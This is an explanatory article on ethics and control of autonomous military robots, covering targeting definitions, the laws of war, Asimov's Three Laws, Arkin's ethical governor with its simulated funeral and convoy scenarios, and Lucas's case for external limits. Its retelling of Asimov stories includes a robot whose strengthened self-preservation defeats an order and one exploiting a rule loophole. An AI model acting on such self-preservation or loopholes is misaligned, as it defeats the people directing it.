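# Internal ethical rules and external limits for military robots

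## Military robots, the laws of war and Asimov's Three Laws

A military robot is a machine that does some of the work of a soldier, sailor or pilot, with an onboard computer handling part of the sensing and steering. Many are unarmed and search for mines, carry supplies or film a road. Others carry weapons, and some of these can pick a target and attack it without a person approving the shot. Engineers, officers, lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about how to keep such a machine from killing people it should not kill. The oldest proposal, which comes from science fiction, is to give the robot rules of conduct that it cannot break. Isaac Asimov wrote three such rules into his robot stories in the 1940s, and some roboticists have since tried to write a version fit for war. Their critics would rather have people impose limits on the machine from outside or keep it off the battlefield.

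### What makes a weapon autonomous

The official American definition of an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). After years of work, a group of government experts at the United Nations settled on its own definition, a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the human operating the system. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chairman told delegates at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

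The international lawyer Sari (2026) compares the American definition with an earlier draft of the UN one. Both depend on the same condition, that no human picks the particular target. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, treats this condition as the core of the definition. It separates autonomous weapons from software that only advises a human on targets, and from a guided missile that flies to a target someone has already chosen.

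The word "selects" can suggest more deliberation than occurs. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, centres on the target profile, the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. A profile might be a radar frequency, a heat signature or the outline of a tank. The weapon compares its sensor readings with the profile and attacks when they match. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, and some autonomous weapons have none. However, the person who switches the weapon on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) puts this uncertainty near the centre of the dispute over such weapons.

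In the UN group's view, the people who write the profile are not selecting the targets. In a session that the United Nations transcribed, the group's chair explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if it is given only a class of targets and determines for itself which objects in that class to attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort armed robots by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

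A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person has approved the target. The Pentagon calls these weapons "semi-autonomous". The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that an operator makes the final decision on each attack.

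With a human on the loop, a weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers, has an automatic mode that works this way. The crew sets the criteria for an incoming threat in advance and turns the mode on, and Aegis then fires at whatever meets the criteria unless somebody intervenes. The mode is useful because a crew that had to approve every shot against a salvo of fast missiles would approve some too late. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems for uses such as this, where they defend crewed ships or staffed bases against sudden or massed attack, provided that they select only materiel, not people, as targets.

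With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. The standard example is Harpy, an Israeli weapon of the early 1990s, which is a small aircraft carrying a warhead. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and Harpy circles there until it detects the right kind of radar signal, then dives on the transmitter and explodes. Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which would make full autonomy in weapons more than thirty years old. But Harpy's targets are relatively easy to identify, because an operating military air-defence radar emits a signal that few civilian objects share. The V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, reportedly uses AI to find and attack its targets where jamming has cut the radio link.

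By the definition above, Aegis in automatic mode and Harpy are both autonomous weapons, and an Altius that waits for approval is not. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends as much on how it is used as on the machine itself. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, so the same hardware could presumably become an autonomous weapon with a change of settings and orders. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a given attack was autonomous. A 2021 UN report described Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. The Turkish manufacturer, STM, disputes this.

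The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is also unclear. The Pentagon lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether a human or the software selected those targets. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive within 90 days, so the American categories may change.

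### The legal duties

Autonomous weapons fall under the same law as rifles and bombs, known as international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict. Most of the argument about robots concerns four terms.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may fire on a truck full of enemy soldiers but not on an identical truck that a farmer is driving to market. Distinction also protects soldiers who are out of the fight because they have surrendered or are wounded.

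Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. If the only available weapon is a bomb that would bring down an apartment block full of people, a commander may have to leave a sniper on its roof alone. The attacker has to forecast both the harm and the advantage before the attack, and the law gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military gain.

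Military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires, and it never excuses what the law otherwise forbids. For example, engineers may blow up a bridge that enemy armour is about to cross, but not the town's other bridges out of spite.

Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when, where and how its members may use force in a given mission. They can be stricter than the law but not looser. Soldiers at a ceasefire line, for example, may have orders to shoot only if someone shoots at them, even though the law would let them fire first at enemy troops. A robot that fired first there could obey the law and still break its orders. The American directive lists rules of engagement separately from the law of war and requires whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon to follow both.

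No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition called for quick negotiations to ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that existing law was enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The conference agreed to two more years of work. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia did not. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" a pact, which may or may not be binding. For now, the limits on any particular robot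 come from general law, national policy, and whatever its designers and commanders impose.

### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov was tired of stories in which a robot turns on its maker. He reasoned that people who built such machines would build in safeguards, as they do with other dangerous tools, and in "Runaround", a short story of 1942, he set the safeguards out in full for the first time. In substance they are:

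1. A robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, let a person come to harm.
2. A robot must do what people order it to do, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so long as that protection does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

The ranking of Asimov's Three Laws matters as much as their content. A lower law counts only when the laws above it leave the choice open. A robot must refuse even an urgent command if obeying it would injure a person, but it must obey any other command even at risk to itself. In theory, this strict ranking settles every conflict between the laws.

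In Asimov's story "Runaround," the ranking of the Three Laws fails to settle a conflict between them. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury with a robot they call Speedy. The equipment that shields their station from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan casually tells Speedy to fetch some from a pool several miles away, without mentioning that their lives depend on it. Hours later the men find Speedy running in a wide circle around the pool, babbling as if drunk.

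Powell works out why. Speedy is an expensive model, so the manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law. The laws act in Speedy's brain as pushes of varying strength, and the Second Law outranks the Third only because it normally pushes harder. Here the order was weak and the drive to self-preservation is unusually strong. Because the danger grows as Speedy approaches the pool, the two pushes cancel at a certain distance. Speedy retreats when it gets closer than that and advances when it moves farther away, so it circles the pool at that distance.

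Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the casual order pulls the robot toward the pool with a constant strength of 2, and danger within 10 miles of the pool pushes it back with a strength of w × (1 − d/10), where d is the distance in miles and w is the weight of the Third Law. In an ordinary robot with w = 1, the push never exceeds 1, so the robot fetches the selenium. If w is 4, the forces balance at 5 miles, where 4 × (1 − 5/10) = 2. An urgent order with a strength of 5 would still have brought the robot all the way to the pool, because the push never exceeds 4. So neither the weak order nor the stronger Third Law would have stranded the robot by itself.

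The men first try to shift the balance by using chemicals to increase the danger at the pool, but Speedy just settles into a different circle. Finally, Powell walks out into the lethal sunlight where Speedy can see him. Because a human is now in danger, the First Law overrides everything else, and the robot recovers and carries him to safety.

Each choice behind the failure was sensible. Owners do not want a careless remark to make a costly machine destroy itself, as it would under a truly strict ranking of the rules. People also often give orders casually. Together, these choices produced the circling, which nobody who wrote or adjusted the rules had foreseen. Asimov designed the situation to go wrong, so the story is not evidence of how often real rules misfire, but it does show that a few clear, fixed rules can still produce behaviour that surprises their authors.

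Fixing a rule can also create a new loophole. In "Little Lost Robot", a later story, people work near radiation that is harmless to them for short periods but destroys robots. The robots keep rushing in to rescue them and break down, so the manufacturer deletes the inaction clause from the First Law in a few robots. This stops the rescues, but a modified robot could now drop a heavy weight above someone, confident that it can catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. The modified law permits this because letting go does not itself injure anyone and failing to catch the weight is only inaction.

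### Why a weapon cannot obey the First Law

The First Law protects every human being, including enemy soldiers. A robot under it could not fire on them, and the Second Law would void any order to do so. Under the inaction clause, the robot would also have to shield enemy soldiers from its own side's fire. The First Law would permit a few weapons. A ship's gun that shoots down only unmanned missiles injures nobody, and the inaction clause would require it to fire. But the same gun could not fire on a piloted aircraft, and Harpy could not dive on a radar with a crew beside it.

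The Second Law also fits war poorly, because it makes the robot obey any human. An enemy soldier could order it to put down its weapon.

Asimov eventually made an exception to the First Law. In his later novels, some robots follow a "Zeroth Law" that puts humanity above any single person, which allows them to harm a person to protect humanity. One of those robots, Daneel, admits that the rule was useless in practice because nobody could determine what injures humanity.

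A military version of the First Law must specify exactly whom the robot may harm and under what conditions. A first version might allow the robot to attack a person only if that person is an enemy combatant who is still fighting, the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and the rules of engagement permit the attack. Asimov's robots only had to tell humans from everything else, whereas this rule depends on a person's status and conduct, a forecast of harm, and the mission's current orders. A person or system must establish each of these before the rule can be applied. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin addressed this task with his "ethical governor", a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against encoded rules and blocks it if it fails.

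### Rules inside, limits outside

Asimov later remarked that ordinary tools already embody something like his laws. A hammer has a handle that protects the hand, and a ground-fault interrupter cuts the power when current leaks out of a circuit, for example through a person's body. The interrupter measures a current without doing anything like moral reasoning. Its engineers considered safety beforehand, when they chose the threshold.

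The same choice arises with armed robots. An internal rule is an ethical or legal rule in the robot's software, which the robot applies to its own reading of the situation. For example, a robot may be programmed not to attack hospitals. Before firing at a building, it has to judge from its camera images whether it is a hospital, perhaps from a red cross on the roof or ambulances at the door. If it mistakes a hospital for a barracks, it will attack the hospital even though it is following a sound rule.

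An external limit is a restriction that people set on the place, time, targets or force of a robot's operation, without relying on the robot to make ethical judgements. For example, a commander might draw a box on a map, check that no hospital stands inside it, and use a robot that cannot fire outside it. The robot only compares coordinates with the edges of the box, so it does not need to tell a hospital from a barracks. If the commander overlooked a clinic inside the box, the robot would not catch the mistake. The limit may well run as software on the robot's own computer, but it is external because people make the judgement about right and wrong. The American directive already contains a requirement of this sort. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intend, and otherwise break off or return to the operator for further input.

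Supporters of internal rules, including Arkin, argue that a robot that checks every attack against the laws of war could restrain its own fire, perhaps more reliably than frightened or angry soldiers do. Supporters of external limits argue that people should make the ethical judgements, and that they can keep a robot safe by deciding where, when and against what it may act. A third group argues that autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for either approach to make deploying them ethical. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also warned, according to Anews, that what these weapons do is hard to foresee and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians.

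## The case for an ethical governor inside the weapon

Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, expects wars to continue and armies to send autonomous robots into them. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he writes that he hopes nobody will ever need such machines, but he thinks the human tendency towards war makes that unlikely. He therefore asks whether the robots can obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. He believes they could eventually do better, and the ethical governor was his first attempt to show how.

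### Better than soldiers, not perfect

Arkin claims that robots could break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do in comparable circumstances, and that this would save civilians even if the robots didn't behave perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers on a certain kind of patrol wrongly kill ten civilians in a thousand encounters, and that robots on the same patrol would wrongly kill four. Arkin would prefer the robots. Showing only that robots will sometimes kill the wrong person doesn't answer his argument, because soldiers do that too.

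Arkin's first reason for optimism is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car coming too fast may have two seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb. If he waits and it does, he dies. A robot can wait, and in the worst case the army loses a machine. In Asimov's terms, Arkin would give his robots a very weak Third Law or none at all.

He also thinks engineers can build robots without the fear and anger that push soldiers towards crimes, and without "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect and ignore the rest. This tendency may have contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. Future robots could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and could combine reports from many sources before firing.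 A robot serving alongside soldiers could also watch everybody's conduct and report violations, and Arkin suspects that its presence alone might make the soldiers behave better.

Some of these advantages don't require autonomy. The operator of a remote-controlled drone is also out of danger, and so can also hold fire. Arkin replies that he worries about "numbed killing", in which people who kill from thousands of miles away lose the sense that their targets are human. He cites press reports from 2010 that blamed a drone crew for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. In a later chapter for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), he adds that a robot has to keep functioning when it loses its communications link, and that humans may decide too slowly to keep up with the machines around them.

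Removing emotion may also remove some restraint. Arkin cites S.L.A. Marshall's much disputed claim about the Second World War that only 15% of some 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Arkin treats this as a shortcoming in soldiers, but a reluctance to shoot people presumably spares some who should not be shot. A robot would not have that reluctance, so any restraint it showed would have to come from its rules.

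Behaving more ethically than soldiers may also not be enough to make lethal robots acceptable to people. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), a final report to the U.S. Army Research Office, summarises an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and the general public. Of the respondents, 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, which fits Arkin's aim, but 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in either open warfare or covert operations. The typical respondent was a young, educated American or western European man with a positive attitude towards robots, and only 11% of respondents were women. The general public in the sample was less accepting of armed robots than the other groups, so a representative sample might well have objected more.

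### What the Iraq survey measured

Arkin's comparison only favours robots if soldiers break the rules often enough to leave room for improvement. His historical evidence includes a study of Vietnam veterans, which found that all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These figures combine witnesses with perpetrators, so they are better evidence that atrocities were common near heavy fighting than that most soldiers took part in them.

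His main modern evidence comes from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a study of American troops' mental health requested by the commanding general in Iraq. The team carried out its assessment between 28 August and 3 October 2006 and collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. It was the first of these teams to ask about ethics, which it did at the request of commanders who wanted to improve training.

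Arkin reproduces twelve of the findings, including these:

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for unnecessarily damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
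| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life or to get important information about insurgents. And 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

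Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, give somewhat different figures for the same 1,320 soldiers. In their table, 44% would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, compared with the 55% implied by Arkin's list, and 31% would report unnecessary destruction of property, compared with Arkin's 43%. They also break down the mistreatment, reporting that 13% of soldiers had damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked someone. A further 11% said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. The discrepancies don't change Arkin's overall picture, but they are a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

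The survey supports Arkin's account of why soldiers misbehave better than it supports any particular rate of war crimes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and so were soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems. Violations were also more common among troops who had lost a team member. The Sun Journal reported that 62% of soldiers and 66% of Marines knew someone who had been seriously injured or killed, or had a casualty in their own team. Warner and colleagues later analysed one brigade and found that the frequency and intensity of combat was the strongest predictor of unethical conduct, and that post-traumatic stress disorder was no longer a significant predictor once they controlled for combat. This fits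 Arkin's view that ordinary people break the rules under the strain of fighting.

However, none of the survey's figures measures unlawful killings. Soldiers mostly admitted to insults, blows and property damage, whereas a governor would restrain lethal fire. Their willingness to report a killing is relevant to whether armies punish crimes, but it doesn't show how often killings happen. So the survey can't provide the human error rate that Arkin needs for his comparison.

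Armies can also try to improve their soldiers. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. The Army did revise its teaching to emphasise battlefield ethics more, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. But nobody had developed a systematic programme by mid-2007, when a second survey of 2,195 soldiers found about the same level of misconduct. The general commanding one division in Iraq then ordered a programme for all his troops. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, leaders showed their subordinates clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed the dilemmas in them.

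Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with 421 soldiers from the same brigade three months after it. Reports of unnecessary property damage fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and willingness to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, so other changes during the deployment may explain part of the difference, and recently trained soldiers may have been more careful about what they admitted. Still, if about an hour of discussion can make this much difference, a robot would have to outperform both the soldiers of 2006 and well-trained soldiers.

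Arkin also borrows a list of reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, recklessness, profit, genocidal thinking and the belief that the killing serves the strategy. He says these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. This is a good point about revenge, but it is weaker for strategy and genocide, because leaders often start those killings, and a robot's rules come from the people in charge.

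### How the governor decides

Arkin built a prototype of the governor with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009. In their design, software called a behavioural controller turns what the robot perceives into actions, including attacks. The governor is a separate component between this controller and the machinery that steers the vehicle and releases its weapons. It checks attacks that the controller has proposed, but doesn't look for targets or propose attacks itself. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe bounds.

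Arkin writes ρ for the controller's proposed response to a situation. If P_l-unethical is the set of all unethical lethal responses, then every response that reaches the weapons must satisfy

ρ ∉ P_l-unethical

When a proposed response belongs to that set, the governor replaces it with the null response, and the robot does not fire. The formula states only the goal, and the practical difficulty is working out whether a particular attack belongs to the set.

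The governor first needs to know what the robot is looking at. For each candidate target, the perception system is supposed to deliver a pair (p, λ), where p is a class such as "combatant" and λ is the system's certainty. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class. If τ for combatants is 0.95 and the system reports (combatant, 0.90), the robot may not attack, though it might move to get a better view. (The numbers are made up.)

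An "evidence generator" then turns the data into logical assertions, simple statements about the robot and its target. One assertion might be that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where the mission allows attacks), and another that it is close to a medical facility. The generator posts the assertions to a shared memory called a blackboard. The governor rebuilds this evidence every time it receives a proposed response, so if a target drives up to a clinic, the next check takes the clinic into account.

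The prototype's rules use propositional logic, in which a statement counts as either true or false. This makes the rules easy to evaluate but discards the degree of certainty. If the threshold is 0.95, targets identified with certainty 0.96 and 0.999 count equally as identified.

The governor compares the evidence with a set of constraints. Each constraint is a record that states whether it is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, whether it is active, and what it means in plain language, so that the robot can report to people why it held fire. The record also contains a logical form for the software to evaluate. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property has the form

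TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" here means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If both parts are true, the prohibition applies and the robot may not attack.

The designers store constraints in two memories. Long-term memory contains prohibitions from the laws of war, which rarely change, and altering them requires a special permission with two keys. Short-term memory contains the current mission's rules of engagement, which can include prohibitions, such as a ban on attacks outside the mission boundaries, and obligations, such as a requirement to attack enemy convoys.

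The governor only considers an attack at all while the robot has authorisation to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. It then applies this rule:

permit ρ only if every prohibition is false AND at least one obligation is true

The governor checks the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if any of them applies. It also blocks the attack if no obligation applies, even if the attack would be legal. A soldier may be free to shoot at a lawful target or leave it alone, but this robot may fire only when its orders require it to. In the UNODA chapter, Arkin explains that the obligation has to come from a human commander.

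Under this arrangement, omitting an obligation is safer than omitting a prohibition. A missing obligation makes the robot hold fire when the people who wrote the rules would have wanted it to shoot, while a missing prohibition may let it carry out an attack they would have wanted it to block. The default protects civilians only as far as the list of prohibitions is complete and the obligations are narrow.

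When the governor blocks an attack, it sends a suppression message to the "lethality permitter", the gate between the controller and the weapons. In the prototype, the robot resumes its mission. The governor also sends the planning software the constraint that stopped the attack, so that the software or a human commander can look for an alternative. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot is supposed to call friendly forces to take a prisoner. An operator can override constraints. A companion program, the responsibility advisor, informs operators of their responsibility for using the system.

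### Choosing a weapon and a release point

An attack that passes the rules can still kill too many civilians, so the governor next searches over weapons and release points. The design follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires soldiers to intend no harm to civilians and also to try to reduce the harm they cause.

The search starts with the most effective weapon for the target. For each release point that would neutralise the target without violating a prohibition, the software estimates the "carnage", which combines structural damage with casualties. It keeps the point with the lowest carnage and checks whether that level is acceptable given the target's importance. If it isn't, or if every point violates a prohibition, the software tries the next most effective weapon. When no weapons are left, the governor blocks the attack.

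The prototype's acceptable levels were as follows, with military necessity running from 1 for the least important targets to 5 for the most important:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin and his colleagues made these values up for the demonstration. At level 5, the table allows any amount of collateral damage, so the prohibitions are the only limit. Someone also has to assign each target its level and decide how many deaths count as "low". Most of the ethical judgement lies in those decisions, and critics doubt that a machine can compute proportionality at all.

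The weapon data were equally hypothetical. For an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles, the software used these values:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The governor tries the most effective weapon first and stops when it finds a weapon with an acceptable release point. It minimises carnage among that weapon's release points but never compares the result with the carnage from a smaller weapon, so its choice can be more harmful than necessary. If a GBU-12 would cause "low" damage and the table allows low damage, the governor selects the GBU-12, even if a Hellfire would have harmed no civilians.

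### The funeral and the convoy

The designers tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulation software. A simulated unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a fixed route over two kill zones, with authority to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks. The designers set military necessity at level 2 because the area contained no high-priority targets. They also made the controller propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

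In the first scenario, the aircraft finds a muster of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator records, among other things, that the robot has identified the target, that the target is a muster, and that it is inside the kill zone and close to a cultural landmark. The software counts the cemetery as a landmark, so both conditions of the cultural-property prohibition are met. The governor blocks the attack without checking the obligations and reports the reason to the planning software.

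The soldiers survive because they are in a cemetery. None of the assertions that the designers list concerns the funeral. If the soldiers had gathered around a grave in an open field inside the kill zone, this prohibition would not have applied, and unless some other rule protected mourners, the governor would have gone on to check whether its orders required an attack. A human observer might hold fire in both places because of the funeral. The law may not require this, since enemy soldiers generally remain lawful targets at a funeral. But the case shows how a rule can produce a result that looks humane without representing what a person would find important about the scene.

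In the second, harder scenario, the aircraft identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy itself would violate no prohibition, and the mission's rules oblige the aircraft to attack enemy convoys, so the governor begins searching for a suitable weapon and release point.

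The governor starts with the GBU-12. It rejects release points that would put the hospital inside the bomb's radius of structural damage, because damaging medical facilities is prohibited. It also rejects points that would damage the apartment building, since level 2 permits only low collateral damage. Eventually it finds a point from which the bomb would damage neither building and estimated civilian casualties stay low. The people in the taxi might still die, but the table allows this, so the governor permits the attack.

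The algorithm, as its designers describe it, would have stopped searching there without trying a Hellfire, whose assumed radius of harm to civilians is a hundredth of the bomb's. A Hellfire might have spared the taxi, but it had only a 20% chance of neutralising the convoy. Firing all four would have raised the chance to about 59%, assuming each missile's success was independent (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). Some commanders would accept those odds to save the people in the taxi, but the governor doesn't compare the options.

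The governor protected the buildings by keeping them outside the area of structural damage, which extends 500 feet in the weapon table. The area of possible harm to civilians extends 2,000 feet. An apartment building 600 feet from the impact would count as undamaged even though its residents were well inside the area of possible harm. Their safety would depend on how the software estimated casualties indoors.

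The scenarios show that at least part of the laws of war can be written in a form that software can apply, which had been open to doubt. The program by Arkin and his colleagues blocked one attack, altered another, and could report which rule had stopped an attack. But the designers assumed accurate target discrimination, which they called a major assumption of the research. They had not yet settled how the governor would combine uncertain evidence from other sources, and they did not measure how often the robot would mistake a civilian for a combatant or overlook a hospital.

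An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a robot observes 100 groups of fighters and 900 groups of civilians. It correctly recognises 90 of the groups of fighters but mistakes 45 of the civilian groups (5%) for fighters. A third of the 135 groups it identifies as fighters are therefore civilians. The governor could apply every rule flawlessly and still permit attacks on civilians, because the robot misidentified them before the governor applied the rules.

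For the same reason, the demonstration does not test Arkin's main claim, that robots would do better than soldiers. To test it, researchers would have to present both with comparable situations and count the unlawful attacks. The simulation included no soldiers and no realistic perception, and its designers chose the two published scenarios to illustrate the system.

### Constraints before the governor, guilt afterwards

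Arkin designed the governor to work alongside ethical behavioural control, another part of his architecture, which builds the constraints into the robot's individual behaviours so that the controller proposes fewer unethical attacks. A controller that keeps proposing attacks on cemeteries is badly designed even if the governor blocks every one. The controller in the simulation was made to propose attacks too readily for testing purposes, and the designers expected any fielded system to have a more restrained one.

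A second companion, the ethical adaptor, acts after something has gone wrong. Arkin and Ulam implemented a psychological model of guilt in software, so that a simulated emotional state could change the robot's later behaviour. According to Arkin, a proof-of-concept demonstration in a military setting showed that it could.

Adding guilt to a robot is compatible with Arkin's argument that robots benefit from lacking emotion, because his complaint was about emotions such as fear and anger, which cloud judgement, while guilt can make a person more careful. Respondents to his opinion survey made a similar distinction, with 75% opposing anger in a military robot, 59% considering sympathy beneficial and 49% saying the same of guilt. In practice, though, the adaptor can only react to harm the robot has detected, so it would not make a robot more careful after the robot had killed a family it classified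 as combatants.

### After 2009

Arkin told the Army Research Office in the final report of September 2009 that the three-year project had met all its goals. The governor, the adaptor and the responsibility advisor existed as prototypes in the simulator, and he had published a book on the whole design, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. But in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy*, which followed the project, he calls the steps so far very preliminary and says it is too early to know whether the venture will succeed. His list of unsolved problems includes telling combatants from noncombatants, translating the law into a form machines can use, and making responsibility clear.

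Arkin's group next adapted the governor for health care, to help people with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, whose relationship can deteriorate as the illness affects communication. A small humanoid robot uses rules from occupational therapy manuals to intervene when the relationship goes outside acceptable bounds. In related work, a group at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School used ethical constraints to keep unmanned underwater vehicles out of forbidden areas, and British researchers worked on formally verifying that an autonomous aircraft chooses the most ethical plan available.

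In 2017, Arkin was still arguing that robots might one day outperform soldiers, for nearly the same reasons as before. In the UNODA chapter, he also acknowledged that putting ethics into machines is difficult because ethical rules are usually abstract, their terms mean different things in different contexts, and two rules can conflict with no clear way to decide between them. He described the field as being in the very early stages of basic research and judged that its use on the battlefield was "likely a decade or two away", or between 2027 and 2037. He still wanted the research to move quickly, because robots were spreading through society whether or not it was ready.

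## The case for limiting the weapon from outside

Militaries already use autonomous weapons that have no ethical governor. Harpy dives on radars and Aegis shoots down missiles, and neither has to recognise civilians, because people decide in advance what each may attack and under what conditions. Supporters of external limits think armed robots should keep working this way. They would put the effort into restrictions, testing and the people in charge, and leave moral judgement out of the machine.

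### Safe and reliable, not ethical

George Lucas, a philosopher who has taught ethics to American naval officers, makes the bluntest case for external limits. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) writes, "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical." He wants them to be safe and reliable, doing what their programmers intend without error or accident, and he wants the programming to conform to the law of war and the rules of engagement.

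Lucas objects in part to the word "ethics". Some people use it for their intuitions about right and wrong, others for good outcomes, and others for obeying the law, so they misunderstand one another. Many engineers hear only hostility to technology. Lucas would rather turn the moral concerns into design specifications. An engineer can build and test a robot to the requirement "release no weapon outside these coordinates", and if the robot fails, the army should not use it until it passes.

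Lucas also thinks machine morality is a distraction. He considers computer models of moral reasoning possible but speculative, and thinks they would take enormous effort, while a machine can obey the law without them. Because a machine has no beliefs, intentions or desires, only the people who design, test and deploy it can commit a war crime or answer for one, and Lucas thinks existing law covers them. Viodi's *Robot Morality* (2013) reported that he told an audience in California that "Machines don't care" and added that they don't have to care to follow basic law.

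Lucas, in *Automated warfare*, gives the example of a crewed submarine that sends out several unmanned underwater vehicles near disputed islands. One of them finds a rival's submarine surveying the seabed for minerals, and the rival flees into a marine sanctuary that a third country administers and that military vessels may not enter. A human captain's standing orders would be to ask headquarters for clearance or give up the chase, and programmers can give the vehicle the same orders. The vehicle only has to detect that it has reached a boundary, then request clearance or stop, without weighing the sanctuary against the value of the intelligence. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the vehicle may often be unable to request clearance, but it can still follow its orders by stopping. The drawback is that the other submarine escapes, and its captain learns that the sanctuary is a good place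 to hide.

This is an easy case, since the vehicle is unarmed and the sea is fairly empty. Lucas chose easy cases deliberately. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' summary of the same talk, *Can a machine have a conscience?*, he said that philosophers love borderline cases, while engineers start with easy ones and move on to hard ones. Robots couldn't handle ground fighting in Afghanistan, so armies would not use them there. They could do reconnaissance or guard zones that are generally off-limits to people.

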